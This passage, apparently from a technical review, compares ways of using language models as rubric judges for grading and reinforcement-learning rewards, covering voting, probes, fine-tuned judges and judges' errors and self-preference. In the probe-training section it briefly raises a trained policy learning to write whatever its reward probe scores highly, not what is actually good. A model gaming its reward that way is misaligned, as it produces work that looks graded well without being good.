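| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

Kappa rose in nine of the 12 cases, and all three declines were in the open-weight Llama models. The biology rubric mostly requires counting correct elements, so an extra step has little to organise, and any mistake in the list carries over into the score. Wang and colleagues stress that the relative gains were largest for the smallest model. Its kappa on science answers rose by 74%, but only to 0.261, which is too low to rely on.

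The single-request judge in this comparison gave its score directly, so some of the benefit may come from writing any text before the score, even an ordinary explanation. A judge that checks one criterion at a time could quote the relevant passage before its verdict with little extra computation, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### One criterion per request or several

Grading the whole rubric in one request takes less compute, but it can be much less accurate on long material. Peng and colleagues found that, compared with grading one criterion per request, grading several together produced changes ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3 on research reports. The losses on coding records were far larger.

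| Criteria per request, coding records | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

A 30-point loss brings a judge that scores in the 80s close to random guessing. These losses are too large and too consistent to be sampling noise, even on the small subset. Peng and colleagues attribute them to the extra work of making several decisions about one long record. Formatting may also contribute, because a request with several criteria requires a structured list that repeats every criterion's identifier, and unreadable output led to random verdicts here too. Counting unreadable outputs is therefore a good first check for a developer who sees a similar drop.

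Dev and colleagues recommend a single request with the whole rubric as the default, which seems to be the opposite conclusion, but they also tested two different ways of splitting the grading. In "criteria decomposition", OpenAI's o4-mini turned a general rubric into subcriteria, and an algorithm set their weights using synthetic answers. This gave larger errors than the single request for all five models, on essays and on HarmBench. In the "list of items" method, the judge checked each item on an existing list in a separate request and added up the results. The next table gives that method's average error as a share of the scale.

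| Judge | Biology, one request | Biology, item by item | Agent records, one request | Agent records, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

The 48 biology answers each had 1 to 22 items to check. Separate requests helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. Separate requests were worse for every model on the records of agents ordering DNA.

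Peng and colleagues counted every wrong verdict on criteria that people had labelled one by one, whereas Dev and colleagues compared only total scores with the experts' scores, so a wrongly accepted item and a wrongly rejected one could cancel out. With decomposition, the experts had given an overall mark without ever seeing the subcriteria, so a judge could answer every subcriterion correctly and still give a different overall mark from the experts.

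For a rubric that already consists of separate criteria, Peng and colleagues' test is the closer match, and it supports grading one criterion per request on long records. For a general rubric that describes levels of quality, Dev and colleagues' results are a good reason not to let a model break it up. Record length alone does not determine whether splitting helps, because it did not help on the DNA-ordering records, which can also run to tens of thousands of tokens.

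Short answers may need fewer requests. Mahmoud and colleagues sent the whole rubric in one request, and GPT-OSS-120B still agreed with their panel on 92% of medical criteria. Where separate requests are necessary, the prompt should put the answer before the criterion so that the serving software can process the answer once and reuse that computation for every criterion (prompt caching).

### How many votes

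A judge that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on the same criterion. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces this variation. If each verdict is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number $k$ is correct with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

When $p$ is 0.8, three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 0.90, five to 0.94 and nine to 0.98. When $p$ is 0.4, three votes lower it to 0.35 and nine to 0.27. Voting therefore makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong.

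Peng and colleagues compared voting with a single randomly sampled verdict. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points from any number of votes. The changes were larger on coding records.

| Judge, coding records | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
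| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes because it was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. On those criteria, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of five 4.4% of the time and a majority of nine never. The zero is guaranteed because the researchers used the same nine verdicts to pick out these criteria, but the drop from 10.5% to 4.4% shows how voting removes the occasional correct verdict.

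Repeated grading did not measurably improve Lin's judges, which gave an identical score 73% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found that extra votes raised Gemini-3-Flash's exact agreement by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. In a majority vote across Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B, the two weaker judges can outvote Gemini-3-Flash, and the vote matched the labels 57.1% of the time, less than Gemini-3-Flash alone.

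### Sending uncertain cases to people

Votes can also show which verdicts to recheck. Korthals and colleagues call their version Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation (SURE). The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and two small proprietary models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano, each graded every answer 20 times, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The answers came from 46 students and covered 130 questions. The most frequent score became the grade, and its share of the 20 gradings became the model's certainty. For example, if a model gave 0.75 in 13 of the 20 gradings, its certainty was 65%.

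The researchers used the first of five assignments to choose a threshold of 70%, then applied it to the other four. Below that level, a person's score replaced the model's. Four people had already graded the answers, so the researchers simulated this step by picking one of their scores at random.

On the first assignment, Korthals and colleagues found that correct grades clustered at 100% certainty, while wrong grades were spread across lower levels. Their regression implies that, compared with voting alone, adding human review multiplied the odds of a correct grade by about 3.7 for GPT-4.1-nano and 1.9 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B gained less because it was already more accurate. Shuffling the rubric lines or asking the model to act as a strict or lenient grader had no clear effect, but mixing languages made single gradings worse.

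According to the published version, reviewing only the uncertain cases took 40% to 90% less time than grading everything by hand across the assignments. When the researchers pooled the three models' scores, 70% to 90% of students' final grades fell within the range given by the human graders. Single gradings were substantially too low, and voting reduced this bias but did not remove it. A later analysis suggested that the larger GPT-5 might not need human review.

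The simulation probably makes the method look better than it is, because the same people supplied the replacement scores and determined the correct ones. The method also misses any mistake that a model repeats in most of its 20 gradings. A training run produces far too many verdicts for people to review, so the uncertain ones would have to go to a stronger judge, which the study did not test. The best threshold differed between models and was lower for the pooled scores, so the threshold has to be set again for each new judge.

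### A default setup and what to retest

No study has tested all of these choices together, but the following setup is a reasonable place to start. The last column lists what to recheck whenever the model changes, including when a provider updates it without changing its name.

| Choice | Starting point | Retest with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Separate criteria that contain the necessary facts, plus a reference answer if one exists | Criteria on which the new judge often contradicts the labels |
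| Prompt | Plain wording that accepts paraphrases, with a short explanation before the verdict | Strict wording, and a few graded examples |
| Requests | One criterion at a time for long records; the whole rubric for short answers if accuracy holds | The largest number of criteria that costs no accuracy |
| Votes | One | Three votes, if repeated verdicts often differ |
| Unreadable output | Send the request again and count the failures | The failure rate and the token limit |

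Each comparison should use the same labelled verdicts for both setups, drawn from the part of the sample reserved for choosing settings. If the new setup corrects $b$ verdicts and makes $c$ correct ones wrong out of $n$ in total, accuracy changes by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, the five examples corrected 54 of 819 verdicts and made 32 wrong, a gain of 2.7 percentage points with a 95% margin of about 2.2. That margin doesn't account for several verdicts coming from the same student. Met and unmet criteria should be counted separately, because stricter wording can improve accuracy on one and reduce it on the other.

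## Training a small judge or reading its internal states

Every setup compared so far uses an unmodified judge model and only the text it writes. Open weights also let a developer fine-tune the model (train it further) on graded examples, or derive a verdict from the numbers it computes internally. In August 2026 Xie and colleagues tried both on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then used some of the resulting judges to supply training rewards.

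### Three ways to get a verdict from one model

In all three methods, the model receives a question, an answer and one criterion.

A judge that grades by generating text is prompted to write 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. Software reads the digit and treats any other output as invalid.

The log-probability method needs no written output. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Here the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the software looks up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at that point. It takes the difference between their logarithms and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

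$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, then $\Delta$ is 1.10 and $p$ is 0.75. The verdict is "met" when $\Delta$ is above 0.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state. The model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. By the last token of the prompt, this list can contain information about the question, the answer and the criterion together. If $h$ is the list, a linear probe computes

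$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A developer builds the probe in four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and save the last token's hidden state from every layer.
2. For each layer, fit $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for met criteria and low for unmet ones. The model itself does not change.
3. On separate questions, choose the layer and the threshold that give the highest macro-F1.
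4. For a new criterion, run the model once and compute $p$ at the chosen layer.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) hypothesizes that judging takes much less capacity than writing, because a writer has to plan a long text while a judge only has to notice what is wrong with one. If so, a small model's hidden states could contain the right verdict even when the model writes the wrong one.

### Accuracy on fixed answers

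Xie and colleagues compared the methods on PointRubric and on 300 science questions with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for both. Each table cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning. The PointRubric scores are agreement weighted by criterion, and the science scores are macro-F1.

| Model | PointRubric, text | PointRubric, log-probability | PointRubric, probe | Science, text | Science, log-probability | Science, probe |
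|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 → 0.560 | 0.582 → 0.604 | 0.802 → 0.820 | 0.413 → 0.607 | 0.433 → 0.605 | 0.793 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 → 0.902 | 0.766 → 0.713 | 0.875 → 0.845 | 0.443 → 0.708 | 0.449 → 0.520 | 0.835 → 0.828 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 → 0.808 | 0.893 → 0.892 | 0.913 → 0.906 | 0.496 → 0.673 | 0.738 → 0.794 | 0.851 → 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 → 0.846 | 0.907 → 0.895 | 0.914 → 0.912 | 0.609 → 0.642 | 0.756 → 0.754 | 0.864 → 0.861 |

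Without fine-tuning, the probe was the best method for every model on both datasets. Its lead was largest for the small models on science rubrics, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.443 with generated text, 0.449 with log-probabilities and 0.835 with a probe.

The 1.7B model's errors in its written verdicts were mostly acceptances of unmet criteria. False positives made up 33.7% of its science verdicts and false negatives 4.2%. The published figures imply that the answers met roughly 62% of the criteria, so the model accepted nearly 90% of unmet criteria, only slightly below its acceptance rate for met ones. The probe accepted about 18% of unmet criteria and 85% of met ones. For example, one criterion required an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass, but the answer mentioned only that hydrogen fuses into helium. The model's written verdict was "met", while the probe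 correctly classified the criterion as unmet.

The comparison favours the probe in two ways. First, the text prompt forbade the kind of explanation that had helped judges in the tests by Pan and colleagues. Second, the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels for 1,000 science questions and its threshold was set using another 200, while the log-probability method used no labels and a fixed threshold of 0. If a model is biased towards "Yes", a higher threshold might close part of the gap, but the study does not report testing this.

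Fine-tuning let the other methods use the same labels, with mixed results. On PointRubric, it raised the score of the 1.7B model's written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902, above its probe, but lowered the 8B model's from 0.888 to 0.846. On science rubrics, written verdicts from the fine-tuned models still scored below the probe at every size. One likely reason is that the models learned to grade a whole rubric at once but were tested on one criterion at a time. A developer who fine-tunes a judge should train it on the same format it will use when grading.

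### How many labels a probe needs, and what it loses on new material

A probe needs few labels. On science rubrics, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 with 50 training questions, 0.805 with 100, 0.828 with 500 and 0.834 with 1,000. Each question has about 15 labels, so 100 questions have about 1,500. GPT-4o's labels for the full training and development sets cost about $12. Because so few labels are needed, a developer could instead use human labels to avoid copying a stronger model's mistakes.

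Probes scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower on a new field than probes trained on that field. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics. A probe trained on medical rubrics scored 0.702 on science ones, compared with 0.754 for a probe trained on science rubrics.

Answers from unfamiliar models caused a larger loss. The fall from 0.835 to 0.741 described earlier understates this loss, because half the answers in the enlarged test were the original ones. The probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3% of verdicts for the original answers and 74.6% on the enlarged test, which implies about 65% on the new answers.

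The probe may partly have learned to recognise the source of an answer. The original answers came from only two sources, and answers from one may meet the criteria more often than answers from the other. A probe on the first of the model's 28 layers, where the model has done little processing, already reached 0.738. Part of the score therefore probably comes from surface features of the text, which would be less useful on answers written in another style. A developer should both fit and test a probe used for training rewards on the policy's own answers.

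### Training a policy with the probe's rewards

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, sampling four answers per question on each pass, and varied only the training judge between runs. They computed the probes' rewards from probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-4o scored each trained model's answers to 100 held-out questions.

| Training judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
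|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B, generated text | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 1.7B probe produced the highest-scoring policy and took 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for the 8B model's written verdicts. Since the 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters, much of this difference may come from using a smaller model rather than from using a probe. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter (8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes) because judging ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate answers and train on them.

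The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that its rewards had saturated, with nearly every answer scoring close to the maximum, so that GRPO got almost no information about which answers were better. They examined eight groups of four answers from the end of each run. The 8B probe gave every answer more than 0.95 in all eight groups, while the 1.7B probe did so in only one. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005 for the 8B probe and 0.032 for the 1.7B probe.

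GRPO's updates can stay large when rewards saturate, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 give the same advantages as the burn answers' 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. The policy would learn just as strongly from differences in the fourth decimal place, which are likely to be noise.

It is also unclear whether saturation caused the poor result or followed from it. The eight groups come from the end of training, when the policy may already have learned to write whatever the probe rewards. The 8B probe's average reward in those groups was 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.506 on the reserved questions. One answer that GPT-4o scored at zero was full of repeated fragments of chat formatting. Rewards from the start of training would help to show which explanation is right.

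The table's macro-F1 scores may also overstate how accurate the probes were during training. For the 1.7B reward probe, the researchers fitted a new classifier on 450 answers, or about 3,400 labels. If they did the same for the 8B model, the probe had fewer labels to learn from than the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A linear classifier can usually fit such a small training set perfectly, which tends to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1. This could have caused the saturation, so there is reason to test the exact probe that will supply the rewards.

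### Whether the probe really trained a better policy

GPT-4o produced the labels used to train the probe and also graded the final policies. Because the probe was trained to imitate GPT-4o, the policy trained with the probe had an advantage in this grading over the policy trained with the 8B text judge, which was not trained on those labels.

As a small independent check, members of the research team compared answers from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe and the untrained model on 100 questions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the untrained model on 6, judged 13 to be ties, and were unsure about 9. When both the human reviewers and GPT-4o had a clear preference, they agreed on 69 of 72 questions. The trained policy also scored 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, compared with 33.5% before training, but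 this gain is uncertain because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

This is good evidence that training with the probe improved the model. But neither check included the policy trained with the 8B text judge, so the only evidence for the probe's lead over that judge comes from GPT-4o. That lead is 0.049, and the intervals overlap heavily. The study reports only one run per judge, and a second run might reverse the order. The 1.7B probe's lead over the 8B probe is larger (0.137) and harder to attribute to the choice of 100 questions.

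### Fine-tuned open judges

Earlier fine-tuned judges such as Prometheus 2 (2024) worked with rubrics supplied by the user. More recent projects have trained judges to check individual criteria for reinforcement learning.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a method for training a judge in two stages on human labels. People mark each criterion as met or not met and write a justification, and the judge first learns to imitate these gradings. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own justification and verdict for each criterion. It earns a reward when the verdict matches the human label, which is easy to check even though the quality of the graded answer is not.

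*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B as a judge on the outputs of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The trained judge then supplied rewards by grading the whole rubric in one pass. This is cheaper than collecting human labels, but a judge trained this way can also learn the larger model's mistakes.

A fine-tuned judge may work poorly on tasks it was not trained for. Xie and colleagues tested Rubric-RM, a pair of open models trained to compare two answers under a rubric. The 4B version gave a readable preference in 63% to 73% of cases, and the 8B version in about 40%. Among readable outputs, the best accuracy was 0.575 on PointRubric and 0.670 on science questions. The 1.7B probe, whose total scores also rank pairs of answers, reached 0.924 and 0.888, but it was trained on examples of the same kind.

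The open-weight RubriX-8B shows the same dependence on familiar material. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose between the levels of a rubric without writing text. The model converts the question, answer and criterion into one list of numbers and each level's description into another, then gives the highest probability to the level whose list is closest to the first. Almost two thirds of its 34,261 training examples come from the data that Kim and colleagues built for the first Prometheus.

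RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time on new rubrics from its training sources, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning and 57.1% for Jev, a proprietary model from TypeSafe that also returns only probabilities. Jev was the most accurate on six of eight sets of human labels from other sources, and Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning was the most accurate on the other two. RubriX trailed Jev by 4.8 points on HealthBench and by 14.1 points on yes-or-no criteria for legal answers. Paramasivam and Rajkumar therefore recommend RubriX mainly where a developer can fine-tune it on similar rubrics. Their own fine-tuning took 2.8 hours on one GPU.

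RubriX's speed matters little for yes-or-no criteria, because "met" and "not met" need only short descriptions. RubriX stores the numbers it computes for each level description and reuses them, so a verdict takes about 28 milliseconds however long the descriptions are. Qwen3-8B took 516 milliseconds with five descriptions of 3,000 tokens each, but only 32 milliseconds with five descriptions of 10 tokens each.

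### The Decider, an open model that returns only probabilities

Perplexity's Decider, a larger model of this kind, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, the open-weight model that did best in the Japanese medical test. A component that outputs probabilities replaces the one that generates text. Decider takes an answer and all its criteria in one request and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without an explanation.

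*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared version 1.1 (released in October 2026) with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 human-labelled judgements. The first two rows below cover yes-or-no criteria, and the others mostly cover ratings, where a judge has to choose the exact level. Each figure is the percentage of judgements that were correct.

| Material | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
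|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Essays by learners of English | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Single chatbot replies | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Long answers to general questions | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
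| Replies in conversations about topics | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| Replies in conversations with personas | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

The Decider was significantly ahead of another judge in eight of 27 comparisons and behind in five. It led all three other judges on the essays and HelpSteer2, and led Luna and Gemini on the chemistry answers. It trailed all three on single chatbot replies, and trailed Luna and Gemini on whole dialogues. On yes-or-no criteria, which most resemble the rubrics used for training rewards, it was within 5 points of every other judge.

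The Decider's lead on HelpSteer2 is weak evidence, because its training data include HelpSteer2 labels for the same four qualities. A judge that gave the same rating every time would score 60.0% there, and the Decider did not score significantly higher. Its lead on the essays is stronger evidence, because none of its listed training sources names that collection. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the essay result.

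The Decider made all 5,003 judgements for about 6 cents, compared with $1.85 for Luna, $4.18 for DeepSeek and $20.60 for Gemini when those three graded one criterion per request. Even when they read the whole rubric at once, the other judges cost 18 to 200 times as much. These are prices for Perplexity's hosted service, not the cost of running a 27-billion-parameter model on one's own hardware.

The Decider's probabilities still need checking against labels. On HealthBench criteria where it put the chance of "met" at 87.5% or higher, its average estimate was 95%, but the physicians' labels were "met" only 78% of the time. Its accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. Adding a fixed instruction that defined "met" and "not met" raised its accuracy by 3.4 points on the chemistry answers but lowered it by 7.6 points on HealthBench.

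A developer can use these probabilities to send uncertain verdicts to another judge. This cut costs on most of the material but raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points over the best single judge, when the researchers chose the uncertainty threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The Decider was often already the best judge, and the judges shared many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test the Decider on long agent records or use it to train a policy.

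## How judges go wrong and why several judges may share an error

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. One may mark a criterion as met when the answer only half meets it, while the other rejects an answer for lacking something the rubric doesn't require. To tell these mistakes apart, a developer can compare the judge's explanation for each wrong verdict in the labelled sample with the wording of the criterion. The judge was too lenient if its explanation skips a condition in the criterion, and too strict if it adds one.

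### Accepting what the answer does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by why the judge had failed. The criteria came from four training runs, one for each combination of judge (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B) and subject (medicine or science). A criterion counted as wrongly credited when the training judge newly marked it as met and all three panel models rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel and wrote one sentence about why the training judge had failed. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano then assigned each sentence to a category. The examples in this table are invented.

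| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Says to cool the burn and then cover it | "Hold it under cool running water for twenty minutes." |
| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Warns against putting ice on the burn | "Use cool water." |
| The judge matches at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | Says to cool the burn for at least 20 minutes | "Run it under the tap for a bit." |

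The first answer leaves out the covering. The second doesn't warn against ice, though a reader might infer from it that ice is a bad idea. The third is on the right topic but omits the time the criterion requires.

The judges' most common mistake, which made up 32.9% of errors, was to overlook one of two required conditions. They did this even though the grading prompt told them to return "met" only if every part of a criterion held. In another 16.6% of errors, which the study classes as unstated content, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. About half of the errors therefore involved an answer that met only part of a criterion. Splitting such criteria should prevent many of these errors, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. RuVerBench probably understates the problem, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined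 several independent conditions.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge had given only two to four times as many, so part of the gap probably arose during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take the similar proportions as a sign that these errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics and not from the blind spots of one model. But OpenAI developed both judges and both of the models that sorted the errors, so the proportions may differ for a Qwen or Kimi judge. The collection also leaves out all wrong rejections and any mistake that a panel model also made.

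### Demanding more than the criterion requires

Peng and colleagues examined the errors of leading judges by hand and also found wrong rejections. In what they call requirement expansion, a judge adds a condition that is not in the criterion, such as particular wording or reasoning. For example, one research report met a criterion by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7 returned "not met" because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

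A judge can also apply its own standard of good behaviour instead of the criterion. One criterion required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

These errors call for different corrections, because the strict wording that should reduce partial matches may encourage a judge that already adds conditions.

### Strict in one field and lenient in another

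A judge's strictness also depends on the material. On coding records, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated optional or inapplicable conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and, like Gemini, accepted near-matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. These descriptions come from reading through the judges' errors, and the study does not report separate error rates for them.

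The figures from Mahmoud and colleagues show a similar change in judges that include open-weight models. The table gives approximate rates, converted as before from their published error shares, using the stricter count of criteria met before training (24.6% in medicine and 30.2% in science).

| Judge | Medicine: unmet criteria accepted | Medicine: met criteria rejected | Science: unmet criteria accepted | Science: met criteria rejected |
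|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 28% | 28% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49% | 4% | 44% | 5% |

GPT-4o-mini was mainly too strict in medicine and too lenient in science. In medicine, both GPT-OSS models were more likely to reject a met criterion than to accept an unmet one. Only Qwen3-30B-A3B was very lenient in both fields.

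In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that rubric judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject. Part of their evidence is a published breakdown of GPT-4o-mini's errors in medicine, but that judge looks mainly too lenient only because most criteria were unmet, which gave it more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. The survey also reports that some judges accept answers with no content, so even a generally strict judge may accept a worthless answer.

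When most criteria describe faults, a lenient judge overlooks faults and so returns "met" too rarely. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) used a rubric of this kind on 302 answers and found four of five judges more lenient than human experts. The exception, GPT-5.4, scored answers 1.1 points too low on average.

Judges are often too strict on rating scales. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and three language models gave lower average ratings than people did for six of seven kinds of material. People gave learners' essays one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while none of these judges did so in more than 4.2%. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that models tended to score essays lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions that the written rubric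 leaves out.

### Whether longer answers get undeserved credit

A longer answer can meet more criteria, so a correlation between length and score does not by itself show that a judge is biased. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from eight stages of training. Length had a correlation of 0.525 with the share of criteria met for criteria that require content to be present, and almost none for criteria that require errors or unwanted content to be absent. Criteria that require content carried 90% of the weight in these rubrics, so a longer answer had many chances to earn points even from an accurate judge.

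Lin found that longer answers to the same exam question scored higher under all six judges, with median rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But one of the two answer-writing models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). Lin concludes that judges with a full rubric reward the criteria an answer covers and not its length. That conclusion is reasonable but not conclusively shown, because a length bonus could have hidden slightly lower quality in the longer answers.

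With a labelled sample, a developer can test more directly whether the judge favours long answers by comparing its false-positive rates on short and long ones. Longer answers may meet more criteria, but that doesn't affect this rate, which is calculated only from unmet criteria. Longer answers may also contain more near misses, which could raise the rate, so it also helps to add irrelevant text to some answers and see whether the verdicts change.

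### Preference for the judge's own family

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers. On two benchmarks, a program could settle every criterion, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured self-preference as

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\text{false-positive rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-positive rate on answers from other families}}$$

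A ratio of 1 means no preference. No program can check the criteria for medical answers from HealthBench, so the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference for those. The table shows six of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Weights | Following instructions | Code tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | proprietary | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
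| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Self-preference appeared in both open-weight and proprietary judges, but its size varied widely. On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio on code was 20, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the ratio is probably high partly because its false-positive rate on other models' code was very low. GPT-5 probably accepts its own faulty code because it makes the same error in interpreting the problem when it writes the code and when it judges it.

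On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. Self-preference affected negative criteria more than positive ones, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals more than those about accuracy.

Judges seem to favor their own answers more strongly when they rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rank all eight models' answers to 620 questions from physicians. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. All eight judges favored their own answers, including the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B, and removing the rubric did not eliminate the effect. The 1.22 figure does not apply to verdicts on single criteria, because Pombal and colleagues found much less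 self-preference there than when judges compared two answers.

A judge's general leniency can look like self-preference. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of the psychological safety of chatbot replies, Gemini rated its own replies 0.99 points higher than two other judges did. But Gemini's average rating across all replies was about 0.70 points higher than theirs, so only about 0.3 points seem specific to its own replies.

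When the policy and the judge come from the same model family, the judge's false-positive rate on other models' answers may therefore be lower than its rate on the policy's answers. A developer who trains a Qwen policy with a Qwen judge, for example, should measure the rate on that policy's answers.

### How often judges make the same mistake

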